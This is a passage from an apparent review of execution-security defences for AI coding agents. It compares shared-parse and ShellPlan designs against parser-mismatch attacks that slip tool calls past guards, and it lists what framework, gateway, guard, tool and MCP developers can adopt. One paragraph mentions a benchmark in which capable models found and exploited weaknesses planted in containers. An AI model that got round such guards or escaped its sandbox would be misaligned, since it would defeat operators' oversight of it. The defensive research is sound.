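The shared parse and ShellPlan were each tested by the people who designed them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave their attackers full knowledge of the defence, and Li fixed part of the evaluation in advance. Both precautions make the results more credible, but designers tend to test for problems they have already thought of. ASU, which a different team built, supports the principle of running the stored call but isn't an independent test of either implementation.

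The reasoning behind the two designs supports them more strongly than their test scores alone. If the executor uses the same object that the guard approved, two parsers cannot disagree, whatever input an attacker tries. The remaining risk is a mistake that breaks this condition, such as a tool that parses a text argument again. Test results matter more for ShellPlan's specifications, because no general argument shows that a specification describes every option of a program correctly.

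In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that almost none compared sandboxes with permission systems on a shared benchmark. This makes it hard to tell how much a plan like ShellPlan's adds for an operator who already has a good sandbox.

### What each party can adopt

Operators can use the full shared parse only if they control the executor, and many don't. A company that uses another firm's MCP server can't make that server verify a seal. But it can send the server a canonical version of the approved call, which any ordinary JSON parser will accept.

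| Party | What it can adopt |
|---|---|
| Framework and SDK developers | Parse each call once and give the same object to the guard and the tool |
| Gateway developers | Forward the approved call in canonical form, without undeclared fields and with a seal |
| Guard developers | Check the parsed call against a closed version of the schema that the executor uses |
| Tool developers | Verify seals; check the current state in the same transaction as the action |
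| Designers of MCP | Require every set of arguments to have one valid reading; let schemas mark JSON text |
| Model providers | Offer strict modes that produce complete calls |
| Operators | Choose narrow tools, keep a separate sandbox and test their own guard and executor together |

Almost everyone on this list can refuse ambiguous input. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend rejecting repeated names, names that differ only in capitalization, names with null characters, and numbers that change when a program reads and rewrites them. This should rarely interrupt normal work, since the models they tested wrote no repeated names in the raw text the researchers could see. Long customer numbers may cause false refusals until developers send them as text. The rule doesn't replace closed schemas or help a filter that searches undecoded text.

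An operator may be able to add a shell-command defence like ShellPlan without waiting for the vendor. Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified coding agent by switching off the agent's own shell and offering ShellPlan as an MCP tool. In a small live test, ShellPlan blocked all five read-only attacks. This defence works only if the agent has no other way to run commands.

A sandbox should stay active regardless of what the guard decides. ShellPlan follows this rule by never changing the sandbox's settings. The sandbox needs testing too. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses deliberately introduced into containers.

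Operators can also run differential tests, which give the same input to the guard and the executor and compare the results. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz published their test software, except for the parts about flaws still under private disclosure. Li's method is more suitable for shell commands. It compares the guard's decision with the observed effects, so it also covers what programs do with their arguments. Operators should repeat the tests whenever a component changes, including after a security fix, because a fix can introduce a new flaw, as one did in the official MCP library for Go.
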